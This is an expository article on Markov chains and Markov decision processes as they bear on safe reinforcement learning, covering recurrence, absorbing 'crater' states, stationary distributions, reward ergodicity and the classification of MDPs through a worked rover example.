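# Discrete-time Markov chains and the reachability and recoverability assumptions in safe reinforcement learning

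## Markov chains and Markov decision processes

A discrete-time Markov chain is a random process that moves from state to state in separate steps. The probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. In *Introduction to Finite Markov Chains*, the opening chapter of their textbook, Levin and Peres trace the subject to a paper that A. A. Markov published in 1906. Researchers have since used Markov chains to model things such as queues, inheritance and games of chance.

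Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, also builds on Markov chains. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, a Markov chain with a choice of action at each step. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that the agent can get back to any state from any other (reachability), or at least that it can regain any ability to earn rewards that it lost through a mistake (recoverability). Under either assumption, the agent can recover from any mistake. Safe reinforcement learning, which tries to prevent serious harm while an agent learns, often cannot make either assumption. Markov chain theory provides precise terms for the properties that are missing in those cases.

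### The Markov property and the transition matrix

Let X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on be the states that a process occupies at successive times. The process is a Markov chain if

Pr(Xₙ₊₁ = j, given X₀, X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁ and Xₙ = i) = P(i, j)

for all states i and j. The left side mentions the whole history and the right side only the present state i. This is the Markov property. The numbers P(i, j) form the transition matrix P, which has one row for each present state and one column for each next state, so that every row sums to 1.

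In *Discrete-time Markov chains*, the first chapter of a widely used textbook, Norris proves that the probability of a path in a Markov chain is the probability of its starting state times the probabilities of its steps. He also proves that, given the state at time m, the process from then on behaves like a new copy of the chain that starts in that state, independently of everything before m.

Consider a rover that works from a base at the edge of a plain. Somewhere on the plain there is a crater. From base the rover always drives out onto the plain. From the plain it gets back to base with probability 0.7, stays on the plain with probability 0.2 and falls into the crater with probability 0.1. It never gets out of the crater. Its transition matrix is:

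| From | to base | to plain | to crater |
|---|---|---|---|
| base | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| plain | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| crater | 0 | 0 | 1 |

We can find the probability that a rover on the plain will be at base two steps later by summing over the three states it could be in after one step, which gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.14. This is the "plain" row of P multiplied by the "base" column, so it is the (plain, base) entry of the matrix product P × P. *Markov Chains*, a chapter of Grinstead and Snell's introduction to probability, states the general rule that entry (i, j) of Pⁿ is the probability that a chain starting in i is in j after n steps. If the starting state is random, with probabilities in a row vector u, the probabilities after n steps are uPⁿ. Four steps after leaving base, the rover is at base with probability 0.518, on the plain with probability 0.288 and in the crater with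 probability 0.194.

Whether a process has the Markov property depends on what one counts as its state. Grinstead and Snell illustrate this with an exercise in which a friend picks at random between a fair coin and a coin with heads on both sides, tosses it repeatedly, and reports the results. The probability that the next toss is a head is 5/6 after one reported head and 9/10 after two in a row. Because this probability depends on more than the latest report, the sequence of reports is not a Markov chain, although the sequence of pairs giving both the coin and the result is. An agent in an unfamiliar environment is like the person hearing the reports. Even if the environment is Markov, as long as the agent does not know the transition probabilities, its past observations carry information about the future that its present state does not.

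### Which states the chain comes back to

State j is accessible from state i if the chain can get from i to j with positive probability in some number of steps r, that is, if Pʳ(i, j) > 0. Two states communicate if each is accessible from the other. This relation divides the states into communicating classes, with each state in exactly one class. A chain with a single class is irreducible. In the rover's chain, base and plain form one class and the crater forms another.

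Accessibility describes whether a chain can reach a state, while recurrence and transience describe whether it will keep returning to one. Norris defines a state as recurrent if the chain, having started there, returns infinitely often with probability 1, and as transient if the probability of infinitely many returns is 0. Every state is one or the other. To see why, let f be the probability that the chain, having started at the state, ever returns to it. The chain starts afresh at each return, so the probability of at least r returns is fʳ. If f = 1, this probability is 1 for every r, so the state is recurrent. If f < 1, it shrinks to 0 as r grows, so the state is transient, and the average number of visits, counting the start, is 1/(1 − f).

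Three further theorems of Norris make this classification easy. The states in a communicating class are either all recurrent or all transient, the chain never leaves a recurrent class, and a finite class that the chain cannot leave is always recurrent. In a finite chain, a class is therefore recurrent exactly when no possible move leads out of it, which can be checked by drawing the states as dots and the moves as arrows. This rule can fail for infinite chains. A random walk on a three-dimensional grid can get from any point to any other, yet every point is transient. Levin and Peres also show that a finite chain always has at least one recurrent class. Consider a route that starts at any state and always continues to a reachable state from which there is no way back. No state can occur twice on this route, so it has to stop, and it can stop only in a class without an exit.

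The crater is a recurrent class with one member. Such a state is called absorbing, because the chain never leaves it after entering. Base and plain communicate, meaning the rover can get from either to the other, but both are transient because an arrow leads from the plain into the crater. Possible return is a much weaker property than certain return, and the two are easy to confuse when an environment is described as one where the agent "can always go back".

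Whether a state in a finite chain is transient or recurrent depends only on which transitions have positive probability, not on how large those probabilities are. If the plain led to the crater with probability one in a million at each step, base and plain would still be transient. If instead the rover could climb out of the crater with probability 0.01 at each step, all three states would form one recurrent class and the rover would keep returning to base forever, though each fall into the crater would keep it there for 100 steps on average. Levin and Peres prove that in any finite irreducible chain the expected time to reach any given state is finite. That time can still be very long, and calculating it requires the probabilities in P.

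### How long the rover lasts

A Markov chain is absorbing if it can reach an absorbing state from every state. Grinstead and Snell prove that such a chain ends in an absorbing state with probability 1. For example, whether the rover is at base or on the plain, it will be in the crater two steps later with probability at least 0.1. So it survives two steps with probability at most 0.9, four steps with probability at most 0.81, and 2k steps with probability at most 0.9 to the power k, which tends to 0 as k grows.

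To find how long this takes, cut the transition matrix down to the transient states. Call the result Q. For the rover, Q has the rows (0, 1) for base and (0.7, 0.2) for the plain. The entries of Qᵏ are the probabilities that the rover is at base or on the plain after k steps. Adding these probabilities over all k gives the expected number of visits to each transient state, and the matrix of these expected numbers is the fundamental matrix:

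N = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + … = (I − Q)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix. The second equality holds for the same reason as in an ordinary geometric series. Multiplying I + Q + … + Qⁿ by I − Q gives I − Qⁿ⁺¹, and Qⁿ⁺¹ tends to zero because the chain eventually leaves the transient states.

For the rover, I − Q has the rows (1, −1) and (−0.7, 0.8). Its determinant is 1 × 0.8 − (−1) × (−0.7) = 0.1. To invert a two-by-two matrix, one swaps the two diagonal entries, changes the sign of the other two and divides everything by the determinant. The swap and the change of sign give the rows (0.8, 1) and (0.7, 1), and division by 0.1 gives N:

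| Start | expected steps at base | expected steps on the plain | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| base | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| plain | 7 | 10 | 17 |

A rover that starts at base therefore lasts 18 steps on average, 8 of them at base (including the start) and 10 on the plain.

One can check the totals without matrices by considering the first step, a method Levin and Peres apply to a gambler's fortune. Let b be the expected time from base and p the expected time from the plain. The rover always moves from base to the plain in one step, so b = 1 + p. From the plain, p = 1 + 0.7b + 0.2p. Substituting the first equation into the second gives 0.1p = 1.7, so p = 17 and b = 18.

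The average is a poor predictor of how long any one rover will keep driving. *Finite Markov Chains* (Kemeny and Snell, 1976) also gives a formula for the variance of this time, which is 286 for the rover, a standard deviation of about 17 steps. More than half of rovers are in the crater by step 13, while about 36 percent are still driving after step 18.

The more important quantity for safety is the probability h that the rover, once on the plain, returns to base before it falls into the crater. In one step from the plain, the rover reaches base with probability 0.7, stays on the plain with probability 0.2, or falls into the crater with probability 0.1. If it stays, its probability of returning is still h, so h = 0.7 + 0.2h, which gives h = 0.7/0.8 = 0.875.

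The fundamental matrix gives the same answer. Kemeny and Snell prove that the expected number of visits to any transient state equals the probability of ever reaching it times the expected number of visits for a rover that is already there. The table shows 7 expected visits to base from the plain and 8 from base itself, so the probability of reaching base from the plain is 7/8 = 0.875, and one in eight trips out of base ends in the crater.

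The rover's chain has only one absorbing state. In a chain with several, the starting state also affects which one the chain reaches. The probabilities of reaching each are the entries of NR, where R holds the one-step probabilities from the transient states to the absorbing ones. A standard example is a gambler who bets one dollar at a time on a fair coin and stops at 0 or n dollars. Levin and Peres show that a gambler who starts with k dollars reaches n with probability k/n, and that the game lasts k(n − k) tosses on average. A gambler who has one dollar and wants four therefore succeeds with probability 1/4, and the game lasts three tosses on average.

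### Actions, policies and rewards

A Markov decision process (a decision process, for short) extends the Markov chain by letting the rover choose an action at each step. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward for each step. Norris's *Markov Chains* lists decision processes among the applications of the theory, in the same chapter as queues and resource management.

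A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, in each situation. Take a policy that looks only at the present state and chooses action a in state s with probability π(a | s). Averaging over the actions then gives a transition matrix:

P_π(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a)

Once the policy is fixed, then, the decision process is an ordinary Markov chain, and everything above applies to it.

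Suppose the rover has two actions at base. It can drive out, as before, or wait there for a step. On the plain it has only one action, with the same transition probabilities as before. The policy "always drive out" gives the earlier chain, with N as computed above. Under "always wait", base is an absorbing state and the crater is no longer accessible from it. Base is therefore transient under the first policy and recurrent under the second, so calling a state of a decision process recurrent makes sense only once the policy is specified.

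A policy can also drive out with some probability q between 0 and 1 at each step. By the same calculation, a rover that starts from base then spends an expected 8/q steps at base and 10 steps on the plain. Lowering q from 1 to 1/2 raises the rover's expected lifetime from 18 steps to 26, so it reaches the crater later on average. But its expected time on the plain is 10 steps for every q above zero, because q doesn't change the danger of each step there.

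In other cases, the choice of policy changes the probability of reaching each absorbing state. In another exercise by Grinstead and Snell, a prisoner named Smith has 3 dollars and needs 8 for bail. A guard offers bets that Smith wins with probability 0.4. The absorbing states are 8 dollars, which frees him, and 0 dollars, which ruins him. If Smith bets one dollar at a time, the probability of reaching 8 dollars before 0 is about 0.096. If he always bets as much as he can, but no more than he needs to reach 8 dollars, it is 0.256.

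We can compare policies by their discounted reward or their average reward. Suppose the rover earns a reward of 1 for each step on the plain, where it does its scientific work, 0.1 for each step at base, and 0 in the crater. The discounted reward of a policy is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. We can also interpret γ as the probability that the process continues for another step. The average reward of a policy is the expected reward per step over T steps, in the limit as T grows, so rewards from any fixed initial period do not affect it.

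The two measures can disagree about the crater. The table compares the policies for a rover that starts from base.

| Policy | discounted, γ = 0.9 | discounted, γ = 0.99 | average per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| always drive out | 3.88 | 9.23 | 0 |
| always wait | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

With γ = 0.9 the rover should drive out, because the good steps come early and the crater mostly comes late. With γ = 0.99 it should stay at home. By the average reward, driving out is worth nothing at all, since every rover that keeps doing it ends up in the crater and earns zero from then on. How much an irreversible loss weighs thus depends partly on how far ahead the chosen measure looks. (Long-run averages also depend on the chain's stationary distribution, a set of probabilities over states that one further step leaves unchanged.)

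### Learning by trying

All these calculations assume that the transition probabilities are known, but a learner does not know them. It has to explore, that is, to take actions partly to find out what they lead to, including actions that look worse than the best one it knows. Because it also changes its policy as it learns, the sequence of states it visits is in general not a Markov chain by itself, though the sequence of states paired with the learner's memory is.

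Regret, the usual measure of what a learner loses through ignorance, is the reward it forgoes compared with a stated benchmark policy. If the benchmark is the best policy and earns an average of g per step, the regret after T steps is gT minus the reward the learner has collected. Regret is sublinear if regret divided by T tends to zero, which means that the learner's long-run average reward matches the benchmark's. For the rover, the benchmark is "always wait", with g = 0.1. A rover that always drives out collects an expected 10.8 over its whole life, with 10 on the plain and 0.8 at base. It is ahead of the benchmark for roughly the first 108 steps, after which its expected regret grows by 0.1 per step forever.

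A learner that has to explore therefore has reason to care which states it can leave again. Suppose the rover has to estimate how dangerous the plain is. It can do so only by going there, and the probability that it returns from ten trips in a row is 0.875 to the tenth power, or about 0.26. It will see exactly one fall into the crater, after which it can no longer use what it has learned. If it could climb out, even slowly, it could repeat the trip until its estimate was as accurate as it needed, then act on that estimate for an unlimited future, and the reward lost in the falls would be negligible by comparison. In an environment with a trap, a state that permanently lowers the best reward still attainable, this reasoning fails the first time the learner falls in, however good its estimation method is.

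## Stationary distributions, ergodicity and the two kinds of average

Suppose now that the rover can get out of the crater. At each step there, it climbs back to base with probability 0.05 and otherwise stays where it is. The other two rows of its transition matrix stay the same:

| From | to base | to plain | to crater |
|---|---|---|---|
| base | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| plain | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| crater | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 |

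The rover can now get from any state to any other, so the chain is irreducible, all three states are recurrent and no fall is permanent. How much the falls matter depends on the share of time the rover spends in each state.

### The stationary distribution

A probability distribution π over the states is stationary if one step of the chain leaves it unchanged, that is, if π = πP. Written out for each state y, this means

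π(y) = Σₓ π(x) P(x, y)

In a large fleet of rovers with a share π(x) in each state x, individual rovers move between states, but the shares stay the same.

For the rover, π(crater) = 0.1π(plain) + 0.95π(crater), so π(crater) is twice π(plain). Similarly, π(base) = 0.7π(plain) + 0.05π(crater), so π(base) is 0.8 times π(plain). Since the three probabilities sum to 1, π(plain) = 1/3.8 = 5/19. The stationary distribution is 4/19 for base, 5/19 for the plain and 10/19 for the crater, or about 0.21, 0.26 and 0.53.

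Every finite chain has a stationary distribution. Levin and Peres, in *Markov Chains and Mixing Times*, prove this by constructing one from round trips. They take a recurrent state z, count the expected visits to each state between one visit to z and the next, and divide these counts by the expected length of the trip. In the rover example, we can use the crater as z. Each trip starts with one step in the crater. With probability 0.95 the rover is still there at the next step, which ends the trip. With probability 0.05 it climbs out to base, then spends an expected 8 steps at base and 10 on the plain before it falls in again; we found these expected values from the fundamental matrix. The expected counts per trip are 1 for the crater, 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 for base and 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 for the plain, which add up to an expected length of 1.9 steps. Dividing each count by 1.9 gives the same three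 probabilities as before.

Since z itself counts exactly once per round trip, its stationary probability is 1 divided by its mean return time. In an irreducible chain this holds for every state s:

π(s) = 1 / (expected number of steps from s until the next visit to s)

On average, the rover returns to base every 4.75 steps, to the plain every 3.8 steps and to the crater every 1.9 steps. The crater's return time is so short because staying there for another step counts as a return. A stay in the crater lasts 20 steps on average, and the rover then spends an average of 18 steps outside.

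A finite chain has only one stationary distribution exactly when it has only one recurrent class, as Levin and Peres also prove. Every stationary distribution gives transient states probability zero. In the original chain, where the rover never leaves the crater, the only stationary distribution puts all the probability on the crater. By contrast, the chain for the gambler who stops at 0 or n dollars has two absorbing states, and every way of dividing the probability between them is stationary.

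### Periodicity and the two limit theorems

Periodicity can prevent a chain that starts outside its stationary distribution from approaching it. The period of a state is the greatest common divisor of all the numbers of steps in which the chain can return to that state. All states of an irreducible chain have the same period, and the chain is aperiodic if that period is 1. Our rover can return to base in two steps, or in three if it spends an extra step on the plain, so the period is 1. Because the chain is irreducible and aperiodic, it is ergodic.

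A shuttle that always alternates between base and the plain, moving once per step, has period 2. Its stationary distribution gives each place probability 1/2. But if the shuttle starts at base, the probability that it is there is 1 after an even number of steps and 0 after an odd number, so it does not converge to 1/2.

The convergence theorem rules this out for ergodic chains. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of states. Levin and Peres prove that for a finite, irreducible and aperiodic chain there are constants C and α, with α below 1, such that after t steps the chain's distribution is within Cαᵗ of π in this distance, whatever the starting state. In such a chain there is a number r for which the chain can get from any state to any other in exactly r steps. One can therefore treat each block of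 r steps as ending, with some fixed probability δ > 0, in a state drawn afresh from π. The probability that this has not happened after k blocks is (1 − δ)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows.

The ergodic theorem concerns the average along a single path and does not need aperiodicity. Let f assign a number to each state, such as a reward. If a finite chain is irreducible, then with probability 1

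(f(X₀) + f(X₁) + … + f(Xₜ₋₁)) / t → Σₓ π(x) f(x) as t → ∞

from any starting state. The proof cuts the path at each visit to some chosen state. Because the chain starts afresh there, the pieces are independent and have the same distribution, and the law of large numbers applies to them. If f is 1 at base and 0 elsewhere, the theorem shows that the long-run share of time at base is π(base). The shuttle spends half its time at base even though its probability of being there never settles.

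Periodicity is easy to remove. If the shuttle stays where it is with probability 1/2 at each step and otherwise moves as before, its stationary distribution is unchanged and the chain becomes aperiodic. Levin and Peres call this modified chain the lazy version of the original.

Neither limit theorem gives the number of steps the chain takes to get close to its limit. The mixing time is the smallest number of steps after which the total variation distance between the chain's distribution and π is at most 1/4 for every starting state. The 1/4 is a convention, and after k mixing times the distance is at most 2 to the power −k. For the rover, the mixing time is 8 steps.

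A chain can mix quickly even when recovery is slow. If the rover had a one-in-a-million chance of climbing out of the crater at each step, it would stay there for a million steps on average, but the mixing time would be only 25 steps. The stationary distribution would have more than 99.99 percent of its probability on the crater, so the distribution of the rover's state would be close to it once the rover had probably fallen in.

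Chains with infinitely many states need one more condition to have a stationary distribution. A random walk on the integers that steps up or down with equal probability is certain to return to 0, but the expected time a to get from 1 to 0 would have to satisfy a = 1/2 + (1 + 2a)/2 = 1 + a, which no finite number does. The mean return time is therefore infinite, and the walk has no stationary distribution. A state is positive recurrent if its mean return time is finite, and Levin and Peres prove that an irreducible chain has a stationary distribution exactly when its states are positive recurrent. A walk on 0, 1, 2, … that steps up with probability p and down with a larger probability q (staying put when it would step below 0) is positive recurrent, and its stationary distribution is π(k) = (1 − p/q)(p/q)ᵏ. In a finite chain, every recurrent state is positive recurrent.

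### An ergodic chain can be dangerous

The rover's chain is ergodic, yet the rover spends more than half its time in the crater, and one in eight trips out of base still ends there. Ergodicity guarantees that the rover will return to base, but it doesn't limit how often the rover falls, how long it stays in the crater or how much harm a fall does. If a fall damages something and the state records only the rover's position, the chain can return to base while the damage remains.

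The exit changes which policy earns more. With the rewards used earlier (1 per step on the plain, 0.1 at base and 0 in the crater), a rover that always drives out now averages 5/19 × 1 + 4/19 × 0.1, or about 0.284 per step, nearly three times the 0.1 it would earn by waiting at base. When the crater had no exit, the average for driving out was 0. Between stays in the crater, the rover collects an expected reward of 10.8 over an expected 18 steps. If a stay lasts m steps on average, its average reward is therefore 10.8/(18 + m), which is higher than the reward for waiting as long as m is below 90. An agent that maximizes its average reward will therefore accept frequent falls if its stays in the crater are short enough.

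### Averages over runs and averages over time

The expected reward at a given step is an average over many independent runs of the same policy. A single deployed agent has only one run and experiences an average over time. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) ask when the two averages agree. They define ergodicity for the sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, separately from the ergodicity of the chain that produces it.

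Their stricter definition, strong reward ergodicity, requires that at every step t

E[rₜ] = lim (r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T)/T as T → ∞

with probability 1. The left side averages over runs at one moment and the right side averages over time within one run. Since the right side does not depend on t, the expected reward has to be the same at every step, including the first. Few agents start out in such a steady state. Asymptotic reward ergodicity therefore requires only that the expected reward E[rₜ] approach the time average as t grows.

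Baumann and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for each, for a fixed policy in a finite decision process whose transition probabilities do not change:

- Theorem 4.1: if the chain is ergodic and its starting state is drawn from the stationary distribution, the rewards are strongly ergodic.
- Theorem 4.2: if the chain is aperiodic and has a single recurrent class, the rewards are asymptotically ergodic, whatever the starting state.

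Both proofs combine the results above. A chain that starts in its stationary distribution stays there, so the expected reward is constant, and the time average equals that constant by the ergodic theorem. For Theorem 4.2, the distribution converges to π by the convergence theorem, and the chain spends too few steps in transient states to affect the long-run average. The conditions are not necessary, since the two averages agree in any chain if every reward is the same.

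The expected reward of a rover that starts at base is 0.1 at first, then 1, then 0.27, and tends to 0.284, which is also its average reward over time. Its rewards are therefore asymptotically but not strongly ergodic. Asymptotic ergodicity can fail without aperiodicity. If the shuttle starts at base, its reward alternates between 0.1 and 1, so its expected reward has no limit. If it starts at each place with probability 1/2, its expected reward at every step and its time average are both 0.55. Theorem 4.1 would thus also hold for periodic irreducible chains.

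### A bet with a growing mean and shrinking fortunes

The two averages can differ greatly when gains and losses compound. Baumann and colleagues illustrate this with a repeated bet on a fair coin. A player starts with 100 and stakes a fraction α of current wealth in every round. The player gains 50 percent of the stake on heads and loses 40 percent on tails. The reward in each round is the change in wealth.

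The expected gain is 5 percent of the stake, so expected wealth after T rounds is 100 × (1 + 0.05α)ᵀ, which is largest when the player stakes everything (α = 1). Wealth is then multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6 each round, so after two rounds it is 225, 90, 90 or 36 with equal probability. The mean is 110.25, but the player is ahead in only one of the four outcomes.

In a long game about half the tosses are heads. One head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5 percent per round (the square root of 0.9 is 0.949). The mean still grows because a few players have very lucky runs. After 100 rounds only about 14 percent of players have more than they started with, and that share tends to zero as the game goes on.

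With a fraction α at stake, a head and a tail together multiply wealth by

(1 + 0.5α)(1 − 0.4α) = 1 + 0.1α − 0.2α²

This is largest at α = 1/4, where it equals 1.0125. At α = 1/2 it is exactly 1, and any larger stake makes the typical fortune shrink.

| Stake | mean growth per round | typical growth per round | mean after 100 rounds | median after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| everything | 5% | −5.1% | 13,150 | 0.52 |
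| half | 2.5% | 0 | 1,181 | 100 |
| a quarter | 1.25% | 0.62% | 346 | 186 |

For the player who stakes everything, the expected reward in round t is 5 × 1.05ᵗ⁻¹, which grows without limit. But the player's wealth tends to 0 with probability 1, so the rewards add up to −100 and their average over time is 0. Theorem 4.2 does not apply, because each reward depends on the wealth built up so far. Making wealth part of the state restores the Markov property, but the chain then has infinitely many states and no stationary distribution. The logarithm of wealth is a random walk that drifts downward, so every state is transient.

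Baumann and colleagues point out that maximizing the average reward, as defined earlier, also favors staking everything, because it still takes an expected value over runs.

The mean can still be a reasonable objective when results are pooled. An investor who spread money over a vast number of independent players and pooled the results would collect close to the mean. An agent with a single run cannot pool its results, so typical growth is the better guide for it.

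Baumann and colleagues also trained policies for this game with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that adjusts a policy in small steps toward higher expected reward. The learned policies were less ruinous than staking everything, but the players still ended with less wealth than they had at the start.

### Learning for a single run

Baumann and colleagues review three remedies, one of which is to transform wealth so that its changes become ergodic. In the coin game the logarithm does this, since each round adds either ln(1 + 0.5α) or ln(1 − 0.4α) to log wealth, whatever the player's present wealth. The average change in log wealth is the same over runs as over time, and maximizing it gives the stake of one quarter. A learner does not know in advance which transformation it needs, so the method estimates one from how the size of the rewards varies with accumulated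 wealth in a record of past returns. It needs a whole sequence of returns to do this. PPO trained on the transformed changes learned a winning policy, and the method also improved results on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and moving a jointed arm to a target.

Another remedy adds the growth rate of a single run to the objective. The agent maximizes (1 − λ) times its expected discounted reward plus λ times its estimated long-run growth rate, where λ is between 0 and 1. The estimate is a modified geometric mean over a sliding window of recent steps. With λ = 1, this method also won the coin game. Users have to choose λ and the window length, and so far the method works only with a finite list of actions.

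The remaining approach changes the training so that the agent faces the same choice many times within one episode, and each outcome multiplies the wealth left by the previous ones. Suppose the agent can either keep its wealth or take a gamble that multiplies it by 0.6 with probability p and by 1.5 otherwise. The gamble has the higher mean when p is below 0.56, but the higher typical growth only when p is below 0.44. Agents with ordinary training switch to the safe choice near p = 0.56, while agents trained on repeated choices switch near p = 0.44 and so turn down the gamble at p = 0.5. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that all three methods have so far been limited to simple environments.

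Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, keep the average over time but replace the expected reward at each step with a measure of risk. They consider an agent that never stops learning while its environment changes. They require that the agent can compute its risk from a finite stretch of recent observations, and that new observations and changes in its attitude to risk keep affecting its behavior. They call a risk measure that meets both requirements ergodic. They prove that the long-run average of a per-step risk measure is ergodic if the policy's chain has a single recurrent class, or if the agent can get from every state to every other under some policy.

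Their main example is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst fraction τ of outcomes. For the rover that always drives out, the worst half of its long-run rewards are all zeros from the crater, so its CVaR at τ = 0.5 is 0, compared with 0.1 for waiting at base. Under CVaR, the rover should wait for every τ below about 0.8, even though driving out has the higher mean. In an experiment with two states, Rojas and Lee lowered τ from near 1 to near 0 during learning, and the agent switched from the state it preferred when risk-neutral to the one with the better CVaR.

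Rojas and Lee also argue that nested risk measures, which compute today's risk from tomorrow's in a consistent way, cannot meet their requirements because new observations could never change how risky one option looks relative to another. This is doubtful, because the ordinary expected value, updated as information arrives, is a nested measure, and new observations can reverse its ranking of two options.

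### The delivery robot

The mean can be misleading even when losses do not multiply. Baumann and colleagues describe a robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses 1 point for each time step of the trip. A direct route takes 10 steps but goes through a crowd, where the robot has a 0.01 probability of being destroyed on each trip. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns 0.99 × 90, or about 89 points per trip on average, and the safe route earns 80.

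A robot that always takes the direct route has a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 trips and no chance of surviving forever. On average, it makes 99 deliveries before its last trip, worth a total of 8,910 points. A robot that always takes the safe route passes that total on its 112th trip and keeps earning points after that.

Which route is optimal depends on the discount factor γ. Suppose that the robot receives its points at the end of each trip and that γ applies to every time step. The value D of always taking the direct route and the value S of always taking the safe one then satisfy

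D = 0.99γ¹⁰(90 + D) and S = γ²⁰(80 + S)

because after each successful trip the robot is back where it started. Solving these equations gives:

| Route | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 | average per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct | 4,443 | 8,100 | 0 |
| safe | 3,958 | 39,958 | 4 |

The robot should walk through the crowd at γ = 0.999 but not at γ = 0.9999, and the switch comes at about 0.9992. If γ is the probability that the robot's work continues for another step, the switch corresponds to about 1,240 more steps on average, not much longer than the roughly 1,000 that a robot on the direct route survives. The switch also depends on the unit of time: if γ applied to each trip instead of each step, it would come at about 0.92, and the safe route would be better at both values in the table. Baumann and colleagues leave the general relation between discounting and ergodicity in reinforcement learning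 as an open question.

They class the robot's destruction among the cases that break ergodicity, since a robot in an absorbing state can never leave it. This is right for strong reward ergodicity, because the expected reward of the first direct trip is 89 while the average over time is 0. But asymptotic ergodicity holds. "Destroyed" is the only recurrent class on the direct route, and a chain that stays in one state forever is aperiodic, so the robot meets the conditions of Theorem 4.2. Because every robot is eventually destroyed, the expected reward on the nth trip, 90 × 0.99ⁿ, and the average reward over time both tend to 0.

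Asymptotic ergodicity can also fail when nothing goes wrong. Baumann and colleagues consider a robot that may be deployed in either a small town or a big city, with different risks in each. Suppose the robot stays where it is deployed and earns 4 points per step in the town or 2 in the city. If both places are equally likely, the expected reward is 3 points per step, but no robot averages 3 in the long run. A policy chosen for the average of the two places may also be wrong for both.

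## What "ergodic" means once an agent can choose

A decision process yields a different Markov chain for each policy, so calling the process ergodic requires saying which policies must give a well-behaved chain. Some authors require this of every policy. Others, including several who write about safe exploration, require only that for any two states, some policy leads from one to the other.

### The classes of decision process

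The standard classification comes from Martin Puterman's textbook *Markov Decision Processes* (1994). It uses stationary deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Sayedana, Caines and Mahajan (2024), in *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes*, give these definitions for a finite decision process:

- Ergodic (or recurrent): under every policy, all the states together form a single recurrent class.
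- Unichain: under every policy there is a single recurrent class, and there may also be transient states.
- Communicating: for every pair of states s and s′, there is a policy under which s′ is accessible from s. Different pairs may need different policies.
- Weakly communicating: there is a set of states that no action leads out of, within which every state is accessible from every other under some policy. Any states outside this set are transient under every policy.

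A decision process is multichain, rather than unichain, if at least one policy yields two or more recurrent classes. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) point out in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* that many authors also use "multichain" loosely for any decision process.

Papers also differ a little in how they use the strict term "ergodic". *Linear Dependence of Stationary Distributions in Ergodic Markov Decision Processes* requires only that the chain be irreducible under each policy, while *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) also requires it to be aperiodic.

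The table shows which property implies which.

| A process that is | is unichain | is communicating | is weakly communicating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ergodic | always | always | always |
| unichain | always | not always | always |
| communicating | not always | always | always |
| weakly communicating | not always | not always | always |

The least obvious entry is that every unichain process is weakly communicating. Suppose state j is recurrent under some policy. Under that policy the agent eventually reaches j from every state, because there is only one recurrent class. Any two states that are each recurrent under some policy are therefore accessible from each other, and all remaining states are transient under every policy.

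### Certain doom is unichain

Suppose a rover has two work sites, and at each one it can either stay or move to the other. If it always moves, the two sites form one recurrent class. If it stays at one site and moves away from the other, the site where it stays is the only recurrent class. But if its policy is to stay at both, each site is a separate recurrent class, so the decision process is multichain. The process is also communicating, since the rover can always move to the other site, and nothing it does is irreversible.

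Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Deterministic MDPs with Adversarial Rewards and Bandit Feedback*, use such cases to argue that the unichain condition is too strict. When every action has only one possible outcome, a process is unichain only if every two cycles share a state, so any process with two states where the agent can stay put violates the condition. Joining two unichain processes by a path in each direction usually violates it too.

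Suppose again that the crater has no exit. The rover always leaves base on its next step, and on the plain it can drive either fast or slowly. Driving fast has the same probabilities as before. Driving slowly lowers the probability of falling in from 0.1 to 0.01 per step and raises the probability of getting back to base from 0.7 to 0.79. A rover that starts at base falls in after 18 steps on average if it drives fast and 180 if it drives slowly, but it eventually falls in either way. The crater is the only recurrent class under every policy, so the process is unichain.

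Now suppose the rover has another action on the plain, "retreat", which always takes it back to base. A rover that always retreats alternates between base and the plain forever, so these two states form one recurrent class, the crater forms another, and the process is multichain. It is not even weakly communicating, because the crater still has no exit and base and the plain are no longer transient under every policy. The unichain condition therefore fails once the rover has a way to avoid the crater, although it held when the rover was certain to be lost.

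If the crater does have an exit, adding "retreat" keeps the process unichain and communicating but makes it no longer ergodic, because a rover that always retreats never returns to the crater. The next table classifies these examples and one more, in which the rover starts at a landing spot, drives to the two work sites and can never return to the spot.

| Process | ergodic | unichain | communicating | weakly communicating |
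|---|---|---|---|---|
| crater with exit, no retreat | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| crater with exit, retreat possible | no | yes | yes | yes |
| crater without exit, no retreat | no | yes | no | yes |
| two sites, stay or move | no | no | yes | yes |
| landing spot, then two sites | no | no | no | yes |
| crater without exit, retreat possible | no | no | no | no |

### What the classes are for

Theorists introduced these classes to make optimal policies easier to calculate, which helps explain these results. In a unichain process, each policy earns the same average reward from every starting state, as Boutilier and Puterman (1995) note in *Process-Oriented Planning and Average-Reward Optimality*. The doomed rover satisfies this condition because it averages 0 wherever it starts. With the same rewards as before, a rover that always retreats averages 0.55 from base, like the shuttle, but 0 from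 the crater, so both its starting state and a fall affect its average. The unichain condition rules out this dependence on the starting state, but it allows the average to be very low from every state.

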